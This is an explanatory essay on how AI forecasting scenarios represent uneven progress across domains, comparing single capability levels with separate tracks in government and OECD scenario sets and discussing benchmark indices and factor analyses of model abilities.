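# One capability level or several: how AI scenarios represent uneven progress

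## What does it mean to give AI one capability level, or several?

Scenarios of the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have to state how capable AI systems become. Some use a single level that rises faster or slower, while others track coding, science, robotics and other abilities separately. The choice matters because AI systems are far better at some things than at others. For example, *AutoformBench* (2026) tests how well models write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 281 of the 341 tasks, which most people could not even attempt. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same model controlled real robots to insert a plug, something most people do without thinking. The model failed in all eleven attempts, on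 three kinds of robot.

The robots account for part of that failure. The model had no demonstrations to learn from, and on one arm two of the three attempts ended in a joint collision fault. A person working the same arm through the same cameras would probably also find the job harder than usual. But performance is also uneven on tasks that involve no robot. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested GPT-6 Astra on images and compared its scores with published human scores. It scored higher than people on mathematics problems posed in pictures (92.5 against 78.7), but lower on counting objects (82.7 against 94.0) and visual recognition (77.0 against 98.9).

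A scenario set is a small group of contrasting, internally consistent accounts of the future. Planners use it to test plans rather than to predict, and both the OECD and the UK government have published sets about AI. Suppose a labour ministry wants to spend its retraining budget on moving office staff into skilled trades. The plan makes sense if AI masters office work while robots stay clumsy. But if robots improve just as quickly, the ministry will have moved people from one shrinking occupation into another. To test this plan, the ministry needs scenarios that describe AI's ability at office work separately from the ability of robots. If the scenarios differ only in how fast AI as a whole improves, the ministry can test the plan's timing but not how it would fare if robots caught up.

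### Levels, tracks and profiles

Giving AI a single capability level means describing its capability by one quantity, such as a score, a stage or a pace of progress. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk on uneven AI progress, cites a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner as the purest example. Its axis puts the language model GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at that of an elementary schooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high schooler, and a straight line continues to an automated AI researcher or engineer. That axis cannot represent a system that can do research but cannot count.

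A single level is not always a crude description, though. *AutoformBench* compared nine models. In 30 of the 36 possible pairs, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95 percent of the tasks that the lower-scoring one had solved. All nine models solved 129 of the tasks, and no model solved any of another 59. The tasks fall in nearly the same order of difficulty for every model, so a model's total score roughly indicates which tasks it can do. A single level needs such an order, and formal mathematics more or less has one. These results don't show whether tasks involving plugs can be placed on the same scale as proofs.

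A scenario can instead use several tracks, each describing progress in one domain of ability, such as coding or robotics. A system's capability profile is the set of levels it has reached across these domains at a given time.

The words "a system" and "at one time" matter because popular contrasts often combine results from two different systems. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) sets a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad beside a score of 50.1 percent on reading analog clocks. Google's Gemini Deep Think earned the medal, and the clock score is the top model's result on a separate test. Together, the results fairly represent the best that AI could do in each domain, but they don't describe any one system.

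A profile also depends on the tools and code a system is given. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tracing ropes, counting regions and matching shapes in images. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, solved 3.5 percent of the items without tools, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. Coding agents that wrote and ran their own vision programs solved 24.7 to 50.6 percent. In the robot team's test with a pair of dexterous hands, GPT-6 Astra completed none of three grasps on its own and all three when a human had written the basic grasping movements for it. Two researchers could therefore give the same model different levels in robotics and both be right, if only one of them counted what it can do with such help.

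Jaggedness is the unevenness of a capability profile compared with the human one. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparison with people is essential. People are uneven too, so a system with the same peaks and valleys counts as smooth. A jagged system is expert at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. The paper also proposes an index that reduces the unevenness to one number. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the study that introduced the term, gives an early example in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*. Writing a sonnet and writing a poem of exactly fifty words look about equally hard to a person, but GPT-4 was good at the sonnet and kept missing the word count, because it processes text in fragments called tokens, not in words.

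Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues coined "jagged technological frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first posted in 2023, which reports an experiment with 758 management consultants. GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on eighteen tasks but misled them on another, which 84 percent solved without AI and only 60 to 71 percent solved with it. The researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. According to *Phrase*, O'Toole's 2026 note on the term's origin, Mollick pointed Karpathy to the earlier paper three minutes later.

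Two more terms help describe tracks. A verifiable domain is a field where a computer can automatically check whether an answer is right, as in much of coding and mathematics. Toner's counterexamples are business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a choice was right, and planning a child's summer of camps, which is not intellectually demanding but has no obvious automatic score. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The figure applies to the kind of tasks used to measure it, not to AI in general, so a horizon from software tasks gives no information about folding laundry.

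### Three models of how domains move

Scenarios can describe AI with a single capability level or with several tracks. These descriptions rest on different claims about how AI progresses, and arguments about jaggedness often confuse those claims.

The first claim, the uniform level, is that AI is equally advanced in every domain at every date. The second, the fixed-gap assumption, is that all domains advance at one common pace while their leads and lags follow present trends. The third is that the domains are independent tracks, so any of them can speed up or stall while the others continue. The table applies each claim to the same five domains. Agency here means the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without supervision. The numbers are invented, and 100 represents a skilled human professional in each domain.

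| Domain (invented numbers) | Uniform level, 2026 | Uniform level, 2030 | Fixed gaps, 2026 | Fixed gaps, 2030 | Independent tracks, 2026 | Independent tracks, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70 | 100 | 95 | 125 | 95 | 160 |
| Science | 70 | 100 | 80 | 110 | 80 | 115 |
| Persuasion | 70 | 100 | 85 | 115 | 85 | 90 |
| Robotics | 70 | 100 | 35 | 65 | 35 | 40 |
| Agency | 70 | 100 | 55 | 85 | 55 | 95 |
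| Average | 70 | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 100 |

The averages in the bottom row are the same for all three models, and they reach the human professional level in 2030. They don't show which areas have reached that level. Under the uniform level, every area has, including robotics. With fixed gaps, only coding, science and persuasion have. In the last column, only coding and science have, and robotics has hardly moved.

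Let L(i, t) be AI's capability level in domain i at time t, and let g(t) be its common level at that time.

- Uniform level: L(i, t) = g(t)
- Fixed gaps: L(i, t) = g(t) + d(i), where d(i) is the constant lead or lag of domain i
- Independent tracks: L(i, t) = g(i, t), so each domain has a path of its own

In the fixed-gap columns, coding is 25 points above the common level and robotics is 35 below it. These gaps come from present data, so the forecaster has to guess only the common pace. A forecaster who accepts that AI is uneven may therefore still publish a single level, because anyone who knows g(t) can work out the rest.

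The common level in the table rises by 7.5 points a year. At that pace, coding would reach 100 after eight months, persuasion after two years, science after two years and eight months, agency after six years and robotics after eight years and eight months. Doubling the pace would halve these times but leave the order unchanged. The order also doesn't depend on the pace under a looser version of the assumption, in which each domain moves at its own steady multiple of the common pace, so that gaps widen or narrow along a known trend. If present trends have robotics reaching 100 after agency, a faster common pace would bring both dates forward but could not reverse their order.

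Scenario authors should specify whether a fixed gap between capabilities is fixed in points or in years. Coding leads robotics by 60 points in the table, which is eight years of progress at the original pace and four at the doubled pace. Holding the gap at 60 points gives the same results as holding it at eight years only while the pace is constant, and sets of single-level scenarios are usually meant to explore changes of pace.

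If the tracks are independent, the capabilities can rank in any order. The last column shows one possibility. Another has the same starting point and the same average, but in 2030 coding and agency are at 105, science is at 100, and persuasion and robotics are at 95. The labour ministry's retraining plan does well in the first future, where robotics is at 40, and badly in the second.

Each track is still a single level, so it can hide uneven progress within its own domain. The robot team found that GPT-6 Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials, folded cloth on one arm in two of four, and never inserted the plug. On *ManipScope* (2026), another test of robotic manipulation, it succeeded in 185 of 240 episodes. "Robotics: 35" would hide these differences. One could split the track further, but there is no natural place to stop. Morris and colleagues mention frameworks from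 psychology with ten to twenty broad abilities and a European catalogue of occupations with about 14,000 skills. How finely to divide is a practical decision that depends on which differences would change the plan under test.

### What unevenness refutes

The results for GPT-6 Astra are enough to reject the uniform level, because the system beats people at visual mathematics and trails them at counting in the same set of tests. They are not evidence against the fixed-gap assumption, which implies an uneven profile at every date. Lists of embarrassing AI failures, which are common in this debate, also show only that gaps exist now. The serious dispute is over whether today's gaps will behave as they have so far, and results from a single date cannot settle it.

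Testing whether the gaps between domains stay fixed requires following the same domains over time. Morris and colleagues give a small worked example with two of Google's models, measured in standard deviations above or below the human average. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the score on a mathematics competition rose from 1.99 to 2.29, and the score on a set of visual puzzles rose from −1.02 to 0.47. The gap shrank from about three standard deviations to less than two. This is weak evidence against fixed gaps, because the competition has only 15 questions and the older model already averaged 13.2, which left little room for improvement in mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer the figures as an illustration of their method, and two tasks are too few to support a broader conclusion.

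Rapid progress in one domain is also easy to misread. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematics and AI, recalls that scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, were indistinguishable from zero in April 2025. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable had reached ninety. Mathematics may have pulled ahead of other domains in those months, or all domains may have improved together and this test happened to show the improvement most clearly. We can't tell which from the mathematics scores alone. A domain that jumped or stalled relative to its own trend while the others kept to theirs would be evidence against the fixed-gap assumption.

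Old weaknesses can also disappear. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a later test in the same series as those visual puzzles, in which players have to infer the goals of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the game levels. Both sides can claim this result. Someone who thinks the gaps between domains are fixed would answer that, as the common level rises, AI eventually surpasses people in every domain, including its weakest ones, which take the longest.

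Toner notes that many people she talks to expect the unevenness to be temporary. Some of them argue that once AI can do AI research, it will fix whatever it is still bad at. This argument supports using a single level for the far future. For the years in between, it implies that the lagging domains will speed up relative to the leading ones, which a scenario can only express with separate tracks. Toner thinks the jaggedness may well last, and that taking it seriously drastically widens the range of possible futures. A scenario author who uses one level and three paces (slow, medium and fast) has three futures to write, while five independent tracks with the same three paces produce 243.

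## How do published scenario sets describe AI capability?

Scenario authors don't always state which of the three models they use, so readers have to infer it from what changes between scenarios. The UK government's June 2026 set describes coding, judgement and robots separately, but a single score from 1 to 5 determines all three. The OECD uses nine scores, but in its four main scenarios they all move at the same pace. One ability can change while another stays the same only in the OECD's smaller variants or in a set built from yes-or-no milestones.

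### One line from preschooler to researcher

The chart of school stages in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) comes closest to treating AI capability as a single uniform level. It sets the stages beside the growing computing power behind language models, and only the last stage, the automated researcher, has a question mark.

Calling GPT-4 a "smart high schooler" implies that it has all the abilities that occur together in such a student, such as doing algebra, counting, following a conversation and carrying a tray. Toner calls the scale that uses this label her least favourite y-axis of all time. Elsewhere in her talk, she says that some of the best models of 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored around 50 percent on GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions written so that a web search won't give the answer. The same models struggled to tell whether two lines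 in a picture crossed once or twice. The first result would place them well above the high schooler and the second near the preschooler, so an average would not describe their ability at either task.

One could read the line in Aschenbrenner's chart as leading to a single job, AI research. Forecasting when AI can do that job requires only one track, and the school stages loosely mark progress along it. On this reading, the chart supports no conclusion about nursing, welding or office work. Such conclusions need a separate argument that automated researchers will fix AI's other weaknesses.

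Toner illustrates her objection with a box of fluid, heated from below and cooled from above. The temperature predictably evens out in the long run, but for a long time before then the box is full of hot and cold swirls, and a given drop may be in either. She would rather ask what order abilities arrive in, how far apart in time they arrive, and how intensively people can use each one.

### One score for an uneven system

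*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote so that departments could test their policies, also has a single capability axis. It scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. At a capability score of 1, AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones. At 5, it outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities and has a substantial advantage in verifiable domains. Even at 1, systems are much more capable than today's, so the set has no scenario in which progress stops.

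The five scenarios cover only three capability futures, which GO-Science calls trajectories. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3, and Take-Off scores 5. Scenarios with the same score have almost the same description of what AI can do, but differ in who controls it, how safe it is and what happens to jobs.

In all three trajectories, AI is better at some tasks than others. In the slowest, AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity and is about as good as a competent human at well-scoped assistant work. Skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and sensitive judgement calls. Robots do repetitive jobs in controlled places such as factories. In the middle trajectory, AI matches the average person at most cognitive tasks and far outperforms experts in domains where results can be verified. Robots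 manage some work in ordinary surroundings but remain uncommon outside industry. In the fastest trajectory, AI beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and its advantage is clearest in fields like software engineering and AI research. Robots can do complex jobs in many industries.

Verifiable domains lead and robots trail in all three, so a reader can infer the state of robotics from the capability score. This is the fixed-gap assumption in practice, although verbal descriptions can't show whether the gaps stay constant or narrow. The labour ministry that wants to move office staff into skilled trades would find no scenario in which robots catch up while office software stops improving, or the reverse.

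GO-Science could have drawn more capability tracks from its evidence annex, which divides capability into sub-uncertainties including autonomy, continual learning, the physical world and automated AI research. It expects AI to approach human-level performance in certain strategic domains before others, and warns that gains in mathematics and coding may not transfer easily to tasks that are hard to verify. Two futures with the same overall pace of progress could differ in whether those gains transfer, but the capability axis does not separate transfer from pace.

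GO-Science is more cautious about its time-horizon data. It cites METR's measurements, in which the 50 percent horizon on software tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, but notes that the measure is specific to those tasks and doesn't imply the same autonomy elsewhere. It says its higher-capability scenarios draw on several kinds of evidence and on expert judgement rather than simply extrapolating one benchmark.

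Readers can easily forget that warning later in the text. In the slowest trajectory, AI completes tasks that would take an experienced person days, but only in verifiable domains. In the middle trajectory, it completes tasks that could take "a month or longer", and the text doesn't specify a domain. A reader could take this as a claim about remote work in general, which software data alone can't support.

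The phrase "remote human worker", which GO-Science uses to describe the middle trajectory, is problematic because it separates cognitive work from physical work. Toner points out that expecting AI to take over cognitive work but not physical work already assumes very jagged progress. She also doubts that the two can be cleanly separated. For example, an event planner can do most of the job on a screen but will probably do it worse without ever visiting the venue.

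The Department of Health and Social Care's use of the set shows how easily planners can stop treating AI capability as a variable. The department adapted the scenarios for its own planning and took high capability as a baseline assumption, reasoning that advanced AI would exist in any case and that the strategic question was how the health system would deploy it. That may be sensible for diagnostic software, but much of care work is lifting, washing and dressing people, and there it matters a great deal whether "high capability" includes robots. The three scenarios the department picked do differ on robots, but only because Take-Off is more advanced than the other two in everything.

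### Two milestones

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a scenario set from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses milestones instead of levels. It covers developments up to April 2025. CFG started with 25 parameters that might shape the future of AI and kept nine, each either true or false in a given scenario. Two of the nine describe what AI can do.

The first parameter, "economically useful agents", is true if AI agents can reliably plan and carry out well-defined cognitive tasks that take more than five steps and are common in low-to-average paying jobs, and if they reach roughly human level on the relevant benchmarks. The second, "automated AI R&D", is true if agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them that way. The other seven parameters cover topics such as safeguards, the American lead over China and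 international agreements.

The two yes-or-no parameters allow four combinations, so in form this is the independent-tracks model with two tracks. For example, a world can have useful agents without automated research. In practice, CFG ties much of the rest to automated research. It argues that AI is less likely to become highly capable and agentic without it, and it discards as unrealistic any scenario with an AI arms race but no automated research. It also leaves job losses out of the nine parameters because, it says, they depend largely on AI's autonomy, which the research parameter partly captures. The nine parameters therefore don't distinguish an office clerk's prospects from a plumber's, though these may be quite different in a world with automated AI research.

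Milestones have an advantage over scores because people could check, or at least argue about, a claim such as "at least three times faster", whereas a capability score of 3 is largely a matter of judgement. However, this milestone treats a speed-up of 2.9 times the same as none at all. The choice of milestones also determines which abilities the set can represent. It has no parameter for robotics, and it includes political persuasion only as one of the misuses that safeguards might fail to prevent, so a scenario can specify whether the safeguards hold but not how persuasive AI has become.

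### Nine scores and four paces

The most detailed capability descriptions are in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation for economic policy. The paper considers four cases, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In each case, it scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine indicators that the OECD had developed earlier to compare AI with human abilities. A score of 5 means roughly human level.

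Most of the indicator names are self-explanatory. Metacognition is the ability to check one's own reasoning and recognize what one doesn't know. Physical manipulation means handling objects, while robotic intelligence means acting as an autonomous agent in a natural environment. The 2025 scores reflect how the most advanced systems performed in late 2024. The table omits the Progress Stalls scenario because it leaves all of these scores unchanged.

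| Indicator | 2025 | Progress Slows, 2030 | Progress Continues, 2030 | Progress Accelerates, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
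| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Unlike GO-Science, Hobbs and colleagues state the assumption that connects these columns. In all four main scenarios, the relative rates of progress on different capabilities "remain roughly in line with their current trends". This is the looser version of the fixed-gap assumption, in which gaps may change, but on a known schedule. For instance, problem solving and social interaction both start at 2, but if progress continues, problem solving reaches 4 and social interaction reaches 3.

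The historical comparisons suggest that Hobbs and colleagues chose the four paces first and then fitted the abilities to them. They liken a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960, and a slowdown to the discovery of antibiotics after its golden era. They liken steady progress to Moore's law for computer chips, and acceleration to the falling cost of DNA sequencing. Each comparison follows a single quantity rather than a technology that advanced quickly in one use and stalled in another.

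The scores are also too coarse to show much jaggedness. Every indicator in the 2025 column is at 2 or 3, although these systems did well on PhD-level questions and couldn't count crossing lines. Some of the unevenness is lost because one category can combine strong and weak abilities. Hobbs and colleagues mention that leading systems excel at retrieving large amounts of information but mostly can't go on learning after release, and a single score covers knowledge, learning and memory. More is lost at the top of the scale, where two abilities that both score 5 might be equal, or one might be far beyond any human.

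The scores only partly match the paper's own interviews. Hobbs and colleagues asked nine experts whether they expected AI's capabilities to improve in tandem. The experts expected faster progress on well-defined reasoning tasks and slower progress on robotics, creativity, metacognition and problem solving outside narrow domains. Yet in Progress Continues, problem solving and metacognition gain two levels while everything else gains one. The scores may still be defensible, because these two indicators started low and cover some of the structured reasoning that the experts were optimistic about. But presenting them as whole numbers in a table makes the expected order of progress look clearer than it is.

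### What "current trends" means

An endnote to the assumption cites an annex on trend extrapolation. In it, Hobbs and colleagues start from METR's estimates of the 50 percent time horizon and its doubling time for seven kinds of task, and project the horizons to mid-2030. In the stall scenario, every horizon doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress continues, the doubling times stay the same. If it slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last, and if it accelerates, each takes 10 percent less time. Four of the seven kinds of task show how much the domains differ.

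| Task | Horizon at the start | Doubling time | Slows, 2030 | Continues, 2030 | Accelerates, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 2 days | 24 days | over 1 month |
| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 hours | over 1 month | over 1 month |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 1 hour | 2 days | over 1 month |
| Autonomous driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

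Computer use means operating an ordinary computer to reach a goal. AI capability in this domain starts far behind capability in software engineering but doubles faster. In 2030 it is still well behind if progress slows, but ahead if progress continues. Which domain leads in a given year can therefore depend on the pace of progress, even if both keep to their trends. A scenario set that varied only the pace and showed only an average would not show this change in the lead.

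The slowing and accelerating scenarios also strain the assumption they are meant to follow. Let d be a domain's doubling time today, in months. If each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before, then n doublings take

T = d × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3

months, and the next one takes d × 1.3ⁿ, which equals d + 0.3T. After five years, T is 60 and every domain's doubling time has grown by 18 months. Software engineering goes from 7 months to 25, and computer use from 4 to 22. At the start computer use was advancing 75 percent faster than software engineering. At the end it is advancing only about 14 percent faster. The slowdown has nearly evened out the two rates.

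Acceleration has the opposite effect. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, a doubling time that starts at d months falls to d − 0.1T months after T months. After five years, every domain's doubling time has fallen by 6 months or reached zero. For computer use, the formula reaches zero after 40 months. The doubling time for driving falls only from 20 months to 14, which is why its horizon is one day in both of the last two columns. The relative rates therefore stay constant only in Progress Continues. A different rule, such as multiplying every doubling time by the same factor, would keep them constant in all the scenarios and give different results for 2030.

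Hobbs and colleagues give these projections little weight. They call the 10 percent figure relatively arbitrary and point out that the seven tasks don't correspond to the nine indicators. They also used the extrapolations as one input among many, so the score tables don't depend on them alone. Still, anyone who assumes that relative rates will hold has to decide how a change of pace affects each domain, and a rule that seems neutral can narrow or widen the gaps between domains.

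### The eight variants

Hobbs and colleagues accept that the rates might diverge and give each main scenario two variants to illustrate how. The table lists how each variant differs from its main scenario.

| Variant | Main scenario | Changed scores |
|---|---|---|
| A: AI as a Narrow Tool | Stalls | Problem solving 3 instead of 2 |
| B: Simple AI Agents | Stalls | Metacognition 3 instead of 2 |
| C: Simple Robots | Slows | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence 3 instead of 2 |
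| D: Socially-Limited AI | Slows | Social interaction 2 instead of 3 |
| E: Forgetful AI | Continues | Knowledge, learning and memory 3 instead of 4; problem solving 3 instead of 4; social interaction 2 instead of 3 |
| F: Digital-Only AI | Continues | Vision 3 instead of 4; physical manipulation and robotic intelligence 2 instead of 3 |
| G: Artificial General Intelligence | Accelerates | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence 5 instead of 4 |
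| H: Superintelligence | Accelerates | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence 5 instead of 4; all others above 5 |

Variants A to G relax the assumption about relative rates of progress, though Superintelligence mostly keeps it because every ability in it advances further. Hobbs and colleagues describe the last two variants as speculative. Each variant except Superintelligence includes a reason why one ability might depart from its trend. In AI as a Narrow Tool, developers succeed in training systems on specific kinds of reasoning, such as coding and theorem proving, but the skill doesn't generalise. In Simple Robots, new methods give robots some of the flexibility that language models already have with text, so the robots can cope with clutter, poor light and unfamiliar objects. In Digital-Only AI, physical skills fall even further behind cognitive ones than they are now. Simple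 Robots and Digital-Only AI are useful to the labour ministry.

Forgetful AI is the most instructive variant. Memory fails to improve as expected, and two other scores fall as well, because a system that can't remember people is worse company and one that loses track of context is worse at solving problems. (An endnote distinguishes this unwanted weakness from machine unlearning, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system forget personal data.) The variant treats abilities as separate but linked, whereas in a model of fully independent tracks, a stall in memory would not affect the other abilities. Linked tracks are probably more realistic than either a single capability level or full independence, but they require scenario writers to specify which abilities depend on which.

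Variants A to G make only small changes, moving no indicator by more than one level. Robotics never gets ahead of problem solving in any of the twelve profiles, including the main scenarios, so no profile describes deft robots with mediocre reasoning. Nine indicators with five levels each allow 1,953,125 profiles, and Hobbs and colleagues don't claim to cover them all. Twelve is perhaps as many as a policymaker would read. But choosing which twelve to write means judging which surprises are worth preparing for, and present trends hold in all the main scenarios, which have the longer descriptions.

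### How far the sets agree

The GO-Science and OECD scenarios both put robots last at every pace of progress, but the two sets are not independent, so their agreement is not strong evidence that robots will come last. GO-Science lists Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, among the external experts who advised on or reviewed its work. Both texts use the same wording for the fastest pace, at which robots "can handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". CFG also took the method of the UK government's earlier set as support for its own, and sought feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027. Assumptions spread easily in such a small field, and the same capability profile in two reports may reflect a single judgement.

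The table sets out the designs from the most uniform to the most divided.

| Set | Date | Form of the capability axis | Domains named | May domains diverge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's chart | 2024 | One line, marked with human stages up to an automated researcher | None apart from AI research at the end | No: uniform level |
| GO-Science | June 2026 | One score from 1 to 5, with three trajectories described in words | Verifiable domains, other cognitive work, AI research, robotics | No: uneven, but in the same order at every pace |
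| Hobbs and colleagues, main scenarios | February 2026 | Four paces, each with nine scores from 1 to 5 | The nine OECD indicators | Only along present trends |
| CFG | Content up to April 2025 | Two yes-or-no milestones | Useful agents, automated AI research | Yes, between the two |
| Hobbs and colleagues, variants A to H | February 2026 | The same nine scores, changed one to three at a time in A to G | The nine OECD indicators | Yes, by one level in A to G, with some abilities linked |

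## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

A single capability level makes sense if a system's strength in one domain is a good guide to its strength in the others. This is true of the tests that researchers commonly use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. For benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, the median was 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category.

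These correlations are the main evidence for describing AI with one number. They also make it possible to calculate that number.

### How an index turns many scores into one

A composite index gives each model one score, computed from its results on many benchmarks. A plain average would be misleading because models take different tests. Nobody ran the newest tests on the oldest models, and there is little point in giving a new model an old test on which it would score nearly 100 percent.

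Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this problem with a method close to one from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks. It needs three kinds of number:

- C(m), the capability of model m
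- D(b), the difficulty of benchmark b
- a(b), the slope of benchmark b, or how sharply scores on it rise as capability passes its difficulty

The expected score of model m on benchmark b is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(b) × (C(m) − D(b))))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model far below the benchmark's difficulty scores close to 0, one exactly at it scores 50 percent, and one far above it scores close to 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

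| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties and slopes in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. An invented example with two tests, both with a slope of 1, shows how this allows a comparison between models that have no test in common. Model A scores 88 percent on the easy test and 50 percent on the hard one. On this curve, a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the test's difficulty and 88 percent when its capability is two units higher, so the hard test is two units harder than the easy one. Model B took only the easy test and scored 50 percent, which puts it two units below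 A. Model C took only the hard test and scored 88 percent, which puts it two units above A and therefore four units above B. The formula also predicts that C would score 98 percent on the easy test and B would score 12 percent on the hard one.

The slopes are also unknown with real data, so each benchmark needs results from many models. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

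Only differences on such a scale are meaningful. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling both and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this does not mean that GPT-5 is "15 percent more capable."

### How well one number predicts

The evidence for a single capability level depends on how closely the formula's predicted scores match the real ones. The index alone is not evidence, because the formula would assign each model a single number even if its abilities were unrelated. Ho and colleagues write that one number cannot capture capability cleanly, and that they assumed it could in order to see how far the simplest version would go.

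The predictions match the actual scores rather well. On average, they accounted for 81 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71 percent on those with more than 25. The index also predicts the time horizons that METR measured on software tasks, which Ho and colleagues had not included in it. It accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

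Ho and colleagues tested whether scores rise together only because companies train their models for the tests they advertise. They estimated capability twice, once from benchmarks that at least one leading developer had publicly reported and once from benchmarks that none had. The first estimate was higher by 0.12 units on their original scale, on which the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large. So models have also improved on tests that developers don't advertise, as one would expect if the scores reflected a general ability.

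### What is left after the general factor

One way to test whether a single number can summarize a model's abilities is principal component analysis, which treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each test. The points form a round cloud if scores on different tests are unrelated, and a cigar shape if they rise together. The first principal component is the cigar's long direction, and the analysis calculates the share of the total spread, or variance, that lies along it. With five unrelated tests, each direction would hold about 20 percent of the variance. If every pair of the five tests has a correlation of r, the first component's share is (1 + 4r)/5, which is 60 percent for r = 0.5 and 92 percent for r = 0.9.

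Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden abilities, called factors, produce the scores, along with noise and influences specific to each test. It estimates how strongly each test depends on each factor. The researcher has to decide how many factors to allow, usually with the help of a statistical rule.

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study people, who tend to do well on one mental test if they do well on another. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report that the average correlation between human tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 and that a general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in scores. To look for the same pattern in language models, they took results for thousands of models from a public repository, many of them near-copies of one another, and cut the set to 591. They found a strong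 general factor and a narrower one that combines specialist knowledge with reading and writing.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had instead found three factors when they analysed models released between 2020 and early 2023. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Their sample was small and their statistical model fitted the data poorly by the usual measures, but a second method, better suited to small samples, gave nearly the same three groups.

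The *ADELE technical blog* cites these two studies as an example of conflicting results, and attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities. I think the two studies conflict less than their different numbers of factors suggest, because Burnell and colleagues' three factors are positively correlated.

The correlations between the three abilities range from 0.22 to 0.51, which is consistent with a general factor underlying all of them. Models with instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, scored higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling. This finding matters more for scenarios because it means that one step in development can raise one ability and reduce another.

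In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reduced benchmark results to a few components. They found that, within a family of similar models, these components rise steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. If that holds, a forecaster who knows how much computing power the next model will get can predict its scores on many tests.

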